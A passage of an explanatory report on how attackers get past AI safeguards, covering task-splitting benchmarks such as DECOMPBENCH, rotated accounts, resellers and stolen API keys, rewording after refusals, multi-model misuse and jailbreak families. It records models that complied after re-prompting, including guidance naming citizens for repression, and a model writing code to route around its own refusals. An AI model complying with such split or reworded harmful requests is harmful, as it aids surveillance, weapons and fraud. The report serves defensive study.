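Brown and colleagues then tested whether a classifier that reads one message at a time could recognise the pieces. They used Llama Guard, an openly available classifier from Meta, and measured how often it rated a piece of a refused question as more dangerous than a piece of an ordinary WMDP question. Random guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.60 on split questions, compared with 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. After training on examples of each attack, it still did worse on split questions, scoring 0.76 compared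 with 0.89.

### Tests on agents

Two benchmarks from 2026 test agents, which can act on files, databases and other software rather than only answer questions. One of them, *AgentHazard* (2026), contains 2,653 cases in which steps that each look plausible combine to cause harm. Existing guard models (classifiers) could not reliably detect the harmful intent from the divided task descriptions alone.

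In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) compare harmful tasks given whole with the same tasks split into parts. Their benchmark, DECOMPBENCH, has 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with code repositories, databases, chat and file storage. They gave each task to seven models, first as a single instruction and then as a sequence of smaller ones, averaging six per task. When the task was split, they cleared the conversation after each instruction to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for each. The agent could see its earlier work only through the changes left in the simulated workplace.

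Six of the seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole. When Kothamasu and colleagues split the tasks into steps, the same models refused at least one step in only 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks. The share of tasks that an agent completed in full rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused far fewer of the whole tasks, and its completion rate rose from 15.7% to 32.0%.

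Depending on the model, 68% to 97% of the remaining failures on divided tasks were unrelated to safety and happened because the agent made mistakes or could not operate the software. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers attributed to overthinking after reading the records. A newer model's lower success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it has better safeguards.

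Each instruction looked harmless on its own. Three guard models not used to build the benchmark labelled about 97% of the instructions benign, and people who checked a sample of 150 nearly always agreed. This makes DECOMPBENCH a cleaner test than Brown and colleagues' questions, where the guarded models often refused the pieces. But the results are also less representative, because Kothamasu and colleagues designed every task to be divided this way. They show what can happen when a harmful project can be split into harmless-looking instructions, but not how many harmful projects can be.

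The study has other limits. Nearly half the tasks concern financial crime or tampering with audit records, all are in English, and the researchers ran the larger models only once. Another model, GPT-4o, judged some of the outcomes, though software checked about three quarters of the success conditions.

### What the attacker has to bring

In both experiments that reported success rates for divided tasks, a model did the dividing. Brown and colleagues used a small model that could not answer the questions itself as a cheap but imperfect stand-in for a person without expertise. Kothamasu and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Dividing tasks like these therefore does not take rare skill.

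Real projects may demand more of the person in charge than the experiments did. The experimenters supplied a well-defined task and knew what a correct result looked like. Someone building a weapon or a piece of malware has to work out which parts are necessary and notice when one is wrong. The people in the misuse reports often had that knowledge already. Anthropic says the weapons developers it described had expertise in the hardware they were programming, and access to it. Many of the requests from the malware developers OpenAI described required deep knowledge of Windows. Such people could probably divide and reassemble their work without a model's help, but the experiments do not measure how well they would do.

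Reassembling the answers can be harder in a real project than in a test. In Brown and colleagues' test, it meant reading the replies and choosing one of several options, whereas the components of a working system have to function together, and an error in one can spoil the rest. The Yemen group obtained much of its software, but a test flight still apparently failed. Anthropic does not report the cause. As a control, Kothamasu and colleagues gave all 253 tasks, undivided, to a small Llama model whose refusals had been removed. It agreed to all of them and completed none. An attacker might therefore take the trouble to split a project for a stronger model that refuses, because a weaker model that agrees may not be able to do the work.

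How much an attacker gains also depends on what they could do without the guarded model. Brown and colleagues repeated their test with more capable open models in the attacker's role. Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the questions by itself, and sending the pieces to GPT-5 did not improve its score. Llama 3.1-405B, which refused more of the questions, improved from 34% to 71% with GPT-5's help.

Real operators had some advantages over the simulated ones. They could work for weeks, try again after a refusal and test the results on real equipment, while Brown and colleagues allowed twelve calls per question. But they also risked being banned after an account review, which these attack tests did not include. The Iranian operator, the Yemen group and the Moscow buyer all got help from Claude one piece at a time, and all lost their accounts once investigators connected the pieces.

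Some attackers can't easily split a project into harmless-looking requests because they rely on the model to plan it. Unless they use another model for the planning, they have to tell this one what the work is for. Anthropic found that the criminals linked to ShinyHunters often gave the model a general goal, such as making use of a stolen password, and let it work out the rest. In many cases, the operator may not have understood the systems they were breaking into.

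## What do rotated accounts, resellers and stolen keys hide?

An attacker who changes accounts does not have to change the text that a model receives, as they would when using a pretext or splitting up a project. The model may answer or refuse as before, but the developer has wrong or missing information about who is asking, what else they have asked for and whether it has already banned them.

Attackers limit what the developer knows about them by opening many accounts, buying access from a reseller, stealing someone else's credentials, or hiding where they are and what they wrote. These tactics weaken access rules, account review and bans, which depend on knowing the customer. They weaken refusals and classifiers much less, because those safeguards mostly judge text.

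### One person, many accounts

In OpenAI's June 2025 report, Nimmo and colleagues describe a Russian-speaking malware developer who was unusually careful with accounts. The malware, which OpenAI named ScopeCreep, stole passwords and login sessions from Windows computers, and the developer disguised it as a popular tool that draws crosshairs on screen for gamers. The developer signed up to ChatGPT with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another.

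A reviewer who looked at one of these accounts might have found someone trying to fix a failing web request, with no earlier or later activity for comparison. Some conversations were more suspicious, such as one in which the developer wanted the program to set Windows' built-in antivirus to skip certain files, though system administrators sometimes need to do this too.

OpenAI linked the accounts despite these precautions. It credits its large-scale process for detecting cyber abuse but does not explain how it made the link. The developer may have helped by pasting in code and error reports whenever the program crashed, which showed OpenAI the tools and the servers that controlled them. Someone who switches to a new account each time has to keep supplying this context. OpenAI banned the accounts and worked with the company hosting the disguised program to remove it. It saw no evidence that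 the program had spread widely.

The Bangladeshi operator with 29 Claude accounts, whom Anthropic calls GTG-54006, had more reason to hide the volume of requests than their content. The operator made fake news in support of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and used a custom program to request 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. If the operator spread them evenly, each account produced only three or four batches of political news, which would attract less attention than 100 from a single account.

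Each batch was misuse on its own, so the account rotation does not explain why Claude agreed to write it. The operator also kept the same habits across accounts. Anthropic expects new accounts to appear and has built detectors for the operation's behaviour.

Having several accounts is by itself weak evidence of wrongdoing. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team developing software for a swarm of attack drones, but the team used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

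Attackers can also automate the supply of accounts. Google reported in May 2026 that a China-linked group, UNC6201, had tried to use a publicly available program that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another China-linked group, UNC5673, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Attackers do this partly to save money, by using free trials and cancelling subscriptions. Pooling also makes an individual user's pattern of requests harder to see and the loss of any one account less disruptive.

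Some of this software has legitimate uses, such as managing a company's access to several models in one place. Google therefore recommends that providers analyse network data associated with these pooling services. This could reveal a pool even when each account in it looks normal.

### Many people behind one account

Rotation spreads one person's work across several accounts, whereas a reseller relay passes many customers' requests through accounts that the reseller controls. An investigator who opens one of the reseller's accounts may find a long history, but it mixes requests from unrelated customers.

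Anthropic investigated a relay account that a customer had used to produce a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the viruses behind smallpox and mpox. Someone had created the account with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it, and connected through servers in the United States that hid the real location. Within days, the account carried tens of thousands of messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers. The customer seeking the grant had Claude Opus 5 draft the entire application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan.

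The applicant was a state-associated laboratory that planned to work with live viruses. It wanted to identify genes that the viruses use to shut down an immune defence, and to confirm that removing one of them made the virus less harmful. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to shut down that defence. Anthropic's classifiers did not block the work, whose stated aim was to weaken a virus.

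The relay therefore wasn't needed to get this text past a classifier, but it hid information that could have helped Anthropic judge an ambiguous request, such as which laboratory was asking, where it was and what else it had asked for. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. It found roughly 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, and most were ordinary civilian science. Many people who use a relay may simply want a product that its developer does not sell in their country.

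A relay can also expose its customers. Anthropic traced the operator's logins in the orthopoxvirus case to proxies that a banned account farm had also used. Most of the accounts behind the dating-app fraud belonged to Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic says its general measures against account abuse often catch such accounts. So the developer can shut down a harmful operation without knowing what it was doing. But if the developer bans a relay, its customers can look for another.

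Some customers don't know that they are using a relay. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic over ten days, mostly to Claude's larger Opus models. It displayed the answers as if Kimi had written them. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with China's military, loaded surveillance data about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The customer didn't know that Anthropic was involved and so had no reason to hide from it, but was still as hard to identify as someone who had paid for anonymity.

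Resellers can read everything that passes through them. Some save the conversations and sell them to AI developers as training data, and others steal from their customers. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Those resellers could then use the stolen accounts to serve their own customers.

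### What a thief gets from a stolen key

Businesses usually connect their software to a model with an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the customer. Anyone with a copy of the key can send requests in the owner's name, and the provider bills the owner for them. A session token, which shows that a person has already logged in, can be misused in the same way.

Anthropic describes stolen credentials as loot, compute and cover for the thief. The thief can sell them, or use them to run an attack with computing power that the owner pays for. The attack then appears in the provider's records as the owner's activity, which gives the thief cover.

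Stolen keys damage safeguards most by hiding the thief behind the account's owner. The owner has already passed any checks on new customers, and may have a long history of ordinary use in which the thief's requests are easy to overlook. If investigators notice an attack, account records will lead them to the owner. Banning the account would cut off a legitimate customer, and the thief would move on to another key.

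GTG-50029, a French-speaking political hacker acting alone, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys in the spring of 2026. The hacker attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, as well as the companies that supply their software. The hacker collected keys that organisations had accidentally left in public software packages, and rotated between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. The hacker targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. The hacker took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform, then built a search engine that let anyone look up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name.

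The criminals linked to ShinyHunters, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, stole AI keys during break-ins and switched their own attack work to those keys. They used one key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain and probe an identity platform. The records of those attacks carried the name of the company the key was stolen from.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had targeted hotel booking and financial technology companies, then tricked an AI company's automated evaluation system into handing over its credentials, including keys for several providers' models. The operation switched to those keys automatically and continued its attacks on that company and others. Within about four days, it had tried similar methods on roughly thirty AI companies.

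This criminal's stated goal was to get access to an unreleased version of Claude, beyond just free computing power. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach it, but all failed. The attempt matters for any safeguard that reserves risky capabilities for approved customers, because a thief with an approved customer's credentials might get the same access. In all these cases, the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers and did not break into Anthropic's own systems.

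Heavy use of a stolen key can expose the theft, because the owner is charged for it and may notice the bill. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reported that fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a single day. A thief who spread the work over many keys would add less to each bill. Anthropic does not disclose how much GTG-50029 spent through any one key, or whether an owner ever reported the misuse.

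### The trade in accounts and keys

Security researchers call the theft of model access LLMjacking. Sysdig, a cloud security company, defines it as the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models through compromised credentials or exposed connections, and compares it to the older crime of mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* (2024) described an early case, caught by Sysdig, in which attackers used stolen credentials and eventually aimed to sell the access to other hackers.

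In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, in a lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources, used them to reach AI services including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and resold the access. Some members built tools, others adapted and sold them, and buyers used them to make forbidden images, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

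The group also supplied instructions and ways to get around the services' content safeguards. With only stolen credentials, buyers could have logged in under someone else's name, but the service could still have refused to make the images. The package meant that buyers needed little skill at either getting access or bypassing the safeguards. Microsoft's decision to sue also makes sense, because banning the accounts would have punished the customers whose credentials the group had stolen.

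By late 2026 the trade had grown considerably. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for model credentials and victims with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports losses of up to $1 million from the same research. Google's incident responders dealt with victims in finance, retail, technology and transport across North America, South America and Asia-Pacific.

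Theft and resale are often part of the same business. Juma (2026), in *The LLMJacked cloud bill is affecting SA organisations*, describes services called LLM mixers, which pool stolen cloud credentials and API keys and sell access to the models behind them. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reported that thieves use stolen access to create proxy services. Anthropic found that fraudulent resellers replace used-up keys and tokens with other stolen ones. The provider's records name the key's owner instead of the reseller's customer, and even an investigator who realises that the key is stolen has found only the reseller.

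The largest account operation that Anthropic has described was run by operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, which used Claude's answers to train its own models. Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges between these operators and Claude from May to July 2026. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that all three developers were buying from the same suppliers.

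Most attackers don't have Alibaba's money, but they don't need millions of answers a day either. The ScopeCreep developer needed one account per conversation, and a supplier that can replace thousands of accounts for a large customer could presumably sell a few to a small one.

### Hidden locations and missing records

Like a VPN, a proxy passes on a user's traffic so that the provider sees a different network address. Some proxies use home internet connections, so the traffic seems to come from an ordinary household. Changing the address mainly gets around access rules based on location. The Russian drone developers reached Claude through rented commercial servers. The researcher planning bird flu experiments used one in the United States, along with a privacy-focused email service and an automatically generated username.

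A proxy does little to evade other safeguards. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks from an unsupported country, but could still use only the weaker models, because the proxy didn't change the messages that classifiers check.

Users who connect through a proxy can still reveal who they are. The Iranian propaganda workers who registered with foreign phone numbers repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and jobs, and had it produce documents with their institutions' names in the footers. Anthropic matched these details with public information to identify the organisations behind the accounts. In two Chinese surveillance cases, the proxy itself was a clue, because both operations had connected through the same commercial VPN server.

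Zero data retention instead limits later review, although a classifier can still check each message as it arrives. Many customers have good reasons to choose it. A hospital, for example, may not want another company to store its patients' details. But an investigator would need old messages to recognise misuse that looks harmless one message at a time.

The chikungunya platform used both methods for its customers' requests, but its developers did their own work with Claude through resellers and fake accounts that did not have zero data retention. In those conversations, they described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to having their requests blocked. Anthropic seems to have learned much of what it knows about the platform from these conversations. After it banned the accounts in May 2026, the researchers continued to reach Claude through other companies that offered it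 without keeping records. Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biological capabilities would require at least some data retention.

### Attackers who never lose their accounts

Laboratory attackers rarely face these problems. For example, Brown and colleagues' simulated attacker could not lose its account. Kothamasu and colleagues came closer to real account rotation by clearing the conversation after each step, but in their test the attacker did not have to obtain new accounts and no provider tried to link them.

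Laboratory tests that leave out how attackers use accounts can make evasion look easier or harder than it is. A laboratory attacker can make hundreds of openly malicious attempts without consequences, but on a real service that behaviour might lead investigators to every account the person had. A test that gives the attacker only one account can make evasion look harder, because a real attacker can abandon a suspicious history and start again.

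A simple calculation shows what is missing. Suppose that an account lasts for *n* harmful requests before the provider bans it, that a share *s* of those requests succeeds, and that a replacement account costs *c*. The attacker then gets *n* × *s* harmful answers from each account, at a price per answer of:

*c* / (*n* × *s*)

If an account lasts for 50 requests and one in ten succeeds, the attacker gets five answers before needing another account. A provider could double the price of an answer either by halving the success rate or by detecting accounts after 25 requests instead of 50. Laboratory studies usually measure only the success rate. A thief with plenty of stolen keys may pay almost nothing for each one, so neither improvement would cost the thief much money, although replacing keys would still take time.

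OpenAI has not published how many accounts the ScopeCreep developer used, and Anthropic does not say how long the 29 accounts in Bangladesh lasted or what they cost. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the bans made either operation noticeably more expensive.

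## What do attackers do when a model refuses?

After a refusal, people in the published cases reworded the request, settled for a weaker model or turned to another developer. Some also ran models on their own computers, where no developer could ban them. The effect of a refusal therefore depends partly on how good the alternatives are.

### Asking again

In GTG-14021, one of the Chinese surveillance cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, a user who was apparently a police academy student asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese government's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". The methods included stopping people from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive interviews, and closely monitoring their movements and messages.

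The student may have given a more convincing pretext, softened the wording or repeated the request, which sometimes works. Anthropic does not publish the prompts, so we can't tell which.

GTG-84005 was an operation that sold election manipulation in Malaysia. Its platform, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and produced fabricated dossiers about an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly evoked a psychological operation. The operator negotiated blander wording and kept building towards the same capability.

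Relabeling also worked in GTG-04001, the Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. The operator scored employees' articles and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scores gave weight to politics, the operator gave that part a neutral name and kept using it.

The same operator asked Claude to name real people as militants in order to draw security action against them. When Claude refused, the operator attributed the material to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic does not say whether the new version still identified anyone. If it didn't, the refusal may have protected some people from a dangerous accusation, even though the propaganda continued.

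Anthropic reports no workaround for some refusals. In GTG-14010, a Chinese operation to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria, Claude declined several requests for covert interrogation and large-scale fake personas. But Claude helped plan the recruitment and translated the targets' replies as they arrived, so the operator could continue without the refused parts.

### Moving to a weaker or less guarded model

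After being blocked on Anthropic's stronger models, a bird flu researcher switched to Claude Sonnet 4, and then to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. The researcher planned to introduce mutations associated with adaptation to mammals and with airborne spread, and the two models helped with study design, data analysis and writing.

Anthropic estimates that this help was mainly clerical and much less useful than a more capable model's would have been. This is plausible because neither model could perform expert-level biology tasks. However, Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, and it has not published the conversations or compared the answers with a stronger model's. The researcher also stayed on Anthropic's service, where investigators eventually found the work.

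The people who built the platform behind the chikungunya grant application had added a fallback that sent a competitor's model any sensitive customer requests that Claude would refuse. A scientist using the platform might never have noticed a refusal.

After the ban in May 2026 and the operator's quick return, the platform began sending biology requests to more permissive models. Its developers also wrote a test that a new version of the service would fail if it still sent Claude a request that Claude normally rejects. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Honest users also complain about excessive refusals, as the student defenders' experience shows.

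When the researchers sent requests to other models, Anthropic also lost a source of warning, because those requests could not trigger Claude's classifier. Its investigation had started with a blocked request. Claude kept editing the chikungunya researchers' work, which now described the changes to the virus as losses of function instead of gains. Anthropic inferred from these documents that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. Anthropic does not name the other models or say how useful they were, so it is unclear whether the researchers ended up with worse help.

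Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer known abroad as Z.ai, was using distillation, which means training one model on another's output, to improve its GLM models. Before releasing GLM 5.3, it tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Fable's safeguards degraded the results, and Zhipu eventually gave up.

Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, specifically because they judged the safeguards weaker. The other developer's model solved hacking challenges that Zhipu had built from public data on software flaws, while Opus 4.6 mostly graded the answers. Zhipu may have lost little capability by switching, since a model with weaker safeguards can still be highly capable.

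Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, could also give later attackers better alternatives. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the answers it was trained on contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, but if the finding is right, a refusal that sends attackers to another model could achieve less as that model improves.

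### Using several models at once

In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues reported that OpenAI was increasingly disrupting people who seemed to use more than one AI model. A Russian operation called Stop News used ChatGPT to write prompts that were apparently meant for other companies' video generators. A Chinese-language group that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware also asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, though OpenAI could not confirm that the group did so.

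The report also connected an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed in 2025 to the people behind "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted the year before. They may have moved to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT, or used both from the start. In a later case, OpenAI told Anthropic about people in Kenya who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption. The tip led Anthropic to an account producing political posts in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous public opinion.

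People often combine models for reasons unrelated to refusals. The fake-news operator in Bangladesh had Claude write image descriptions, probably for use in other models, because Claude does not generate images. The dating-app studio used a small model from another company to suggest replies for its paid workers, and a third model to edit profile pictures. The number of operations that use several models is therefore a poor measure of how many are getting round a refusal.

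The same caution applies to models that attackers run themselves. In GTG-17002, a China-based defence researcher used Claude to build software for jamming radars and choosing which air defences to attack first. The researcher connected the software to another model, which they ran on an internal network. In GTG-50027, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform used models installed on the agency's premises. Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account stopped further design work with Claude but did not affect the platform.

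Anthropic does not report that a refusal prompted either of these choices. A military researcher or an intelligence agency has good reason to keep its data away from a foreign company even if the model never refuses a request. Still, the Malian case shows that a person can use a model with safeguards to build a system that later runs without that model.

### A laboratory test of combined models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker who avoids refusals by splitting a task between two models. The attacker gives the difficult but harmless part to a capable model with safeguards, and the easy but harmful part to a weaker model that will comply.

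In their formal description, the attacker chooses a model *m* and a prompt *x* at each step, after seeing everything produced so far, and receives an output *o* = *m*(*x*). A test *r* gives *r*(*o*) = 1 if the output is what the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. The attacker succeeds if an output scores 1 within a fixed number of steps and fails otherwise. With only one model available, this is ordinary misuse of that model. A second model helps the attacker only if its strengths differ from those of the first.

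In one experiment, the attacker wanted working code with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers used 100 programming problems, with three possible flaws for each. A version of Claude 3 solved each problem without any mention of a flaw, and an openly available model then added one. GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw.

For hacking scripts, where the harmful part was harder to separate, the weak model proposed three related but harmless tasks. The guarded model solved these, and the weak model used the solutions as examples when attempting the original task. Another experiment combined two image generators to make explicit pictures. The researchers graded the pictures themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one.

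The table gives success rates in percent. The rate for a model working alone comes from asking it directly or, if the researchers also tested splitting the task within that model, from whichever method succeeded more often.

| Task | Weak model | Weak model alone | Guarded model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code, with Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | 3.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Flawed code, with Claude 3 Opus | Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 0.0 | 49.7 |
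| Flawed code, with Claude 3 Opus | Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| Hacking scripts, with Claude 3 Opus | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings, with DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |

Most of the improvement came from using two models with different strengths, since splitting the task within one model achieved much less. In the code experiment, the Claude models nearly always refused the harmful requests, while most of the weak models answered but often wrote poor code.

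The improvement varied widely, however. Claude raised Llama 2 70B's success rate by 39 percentage points but Mixtral's by only six. The results only partly support Jones and colleagues' conclusion that this kind of misuse would grow as both weak and guarded models improved. Working alone on the code task, Mixtral did slightly better than Mistral 7B, but it did much worse when each was combined with Claude 3 Opus. For several weak models, the choice of guarded model made little difference.

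The experiments also relied heavily on artificial material. A Claude model wrote the programming problems and hacking tasks, and GPT-4 graded the results. In a separate test of manipulative tweets, GPT-4 simulated the people whose opinions the tweets were meant to change. Jones and colleagues also tried few jailbreaks, so they could not say whether combining models worked better than jailbreaking the guarded model to do the whole task.

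In a later test by Brown and colleagues with biology questions, GPT-5's replies did not help an open model that could already answer most of the questions. This suggests that once an unguarded model is good enough for a task, an attacker has little need of a guarded one, and its refusal accomplishes little.

When a model refuses part of a project, an attacker may do that part elsewhere and still use the model for the rest. Several misuse cases involved this division of work. For example, the chikungunya platform sent sensitive requests elsewhere while Claude edited the research.

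### Does moving misuse elsewhere reduce it?

One view is that refusals merely displace misuse. The clearest support comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who has since become prime minister. The proposal included negative comments, complaints from supposed foreign residents and accusations of far-right links. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

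OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes on several websites, but apparently none of these hashtags and memes were made with its models. OpenAI could not confirm the user's claim that teams in their province were experimenting with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. It is therefore unclear whether another model or people did the planning that the model had refused to do.

The campaign against Takaichi attracted almost no attention. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and its most-viewed meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. If ChatGPT had not refused, its better text might still have made little difference, because propaganda made with ChatGPT often fails too. In a separate Russian operation, different accounts posted tweets generated from a single prompt. The most successful tweet got more than 150,000 views and the least successful got 57, probably because the first account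 had over 600,000 followers and the second had 827.

The opposing view is that driving attackers to weaker models is a gain because those models give less help. The best support for this comes from the bird flu case and from Kothamasu and colleagues' small unguarded model, which failed to complete any harmful task. The size of the gain probably depends on the kind of work. A weaker model may be adequate for writing insults and making memes, which take little skill, whereas a stronger model can add more to difficult biology or hacking.

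OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users in China who reached ChatGPT through VPNs to write propaganda. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but OpenAI does not say whether the users got them elsewhere. The user in the Takaichi case described a strategy that emphasised locally run Chinese models, and OpenAI could not explain why the users chose ChatGPT. The users may have found it better, or just more familiar.

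Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or its still more capable Mythos models apart from one distillation campaign. Strong safeguards may have kept attackers on less capable models, which would be a gain if those models helped them less. But attackers had fewer opportunities to misuse Fable and Mythos than older models, because Anthropic does not offer Mythos to the general public and launched Fable partway through the period the report covers.

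We can't compare what the same person achieved with and without a refusal in any of these cases. The cases also leave out the people for whom refusals worked best, since someone who gives up after one refusal is unlikely to become a case study. The first developer can also lose track of someone who moves entirely to another service. OpenAI learned from the user's later request for help with the progress report that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead.

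## What do laboratory jailbreak studies test, and what have they found?

Early jailbreak studies mostly tested models whose only protection was their own refusals. Since 2025, companies and governments have also published tests of systems closer to those the public uses. In these tests, skilled people try to get past classifiers placed around the model.

### The main families of attack

Role-play attacks, such as the "Do Anything Now" prompts, exploit a model's training to follow instructions. The US Government Accountability Office wrote in *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) that developers had programmed their systems to block the "Do Anything Now" prompts, but that role-play could still work, especially when combined with other techniques.

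Machine-optimised attacks use software to search for text that makes a model comply. The text may look like nonsense to a person, but it works because a model can react strongly to patterns that its developer never thought to train against. PAIR, which Glukhov and colleagues compared with task splitting, belongs to a related group of attacks that use other models to search.

In gradual attacks, the attacker begins a conversation with something harmless and moves towards the forbidden subject in small steps. This exploits the model's tendency to continue a discussion that has been acceptable so far. Attacks that use very long prompts exploit a model's tendency to imitate the examples it is given. With enough examples, this tendency can outweigh the model's safety training.

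Encoding attacks disguise the request or the answer in a form that the model's safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or an uncommon language. They can also exploit a difference in ability between the model and the classifier monitoring it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a more capable model may be easier to attack because it can converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot read.

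### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate depends heavily on which attempts the researchers include and what the grader accepts.

*Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), reported how often jailbreaks succeeded against models that had ordinary safety training and no classifiers. The success rate was about 14% on a sample of prompts written by human red-teamers and 86% on a collection of attacks assembled from known techniques.

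The second collection contained only prompts that had worked on a "helpful-only" model, which its developer trained to be useful but not to refuse. The first collection had no such filter, and even a helpful-only model scored only about 16% on it. Most of its prompts would therefore have failed on a model without safeguards, probably because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get them past the safeguards. The graders also applied different standards. Readers can't learn much about a model from either figure without knowing which prompts produced it.

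Many early studies counted an attack as successful if the model did not refuse, even when the answer was vague or wrong. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, instead scored how specific and convincing the answer was, and found that earlier methods had overstated how well jailbreaks worked. A related problem is that a model under attack often becomes worse at the task, so the attacker gets a poorer answer. A 2025 paper, *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this problem its name.

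*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses under two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Guessing among the four options would get 25%. Someone using the second attack would have received answers little better than guesses, and a beginner might not have noticed.

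The gap between the two attacks is less reassuring, because attackers can look for a method that preserves more of the model's accuracy, and they can apparently find one. AISI says its best jailbreaks extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

An average success rate also does not show whether the same attack works every time. Sharma and colleagues argue that for weapons of mass destruction, the main danger is a universal jailbreak, which works across most harmful questions in a domain. A beginner would need help with many steps and could not easily tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so a method that worked only occasionally would be of limited use.

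They illustrate this with a simple model of a project that takes *N* steps. Their most successful red-teamer got detailed answers to six questions out of ten, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and partial information otherwise. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is:

0.6<sup>*N*</sup>

That is about 8% for five steps and 0.6% for ten. The calculation probably overstates how well the safeguards work, because a real attacker could retry a failed step, look up the missing part elsewhere or make do with partial information. Sharma and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration, not an estimate.

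### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow or block. The list for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of school chemistry but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model writes example requests and answers for each category. The developers then translate, paraphrase and disguise the examples, partly with known jailbreaks, and train two classifiers on the results.

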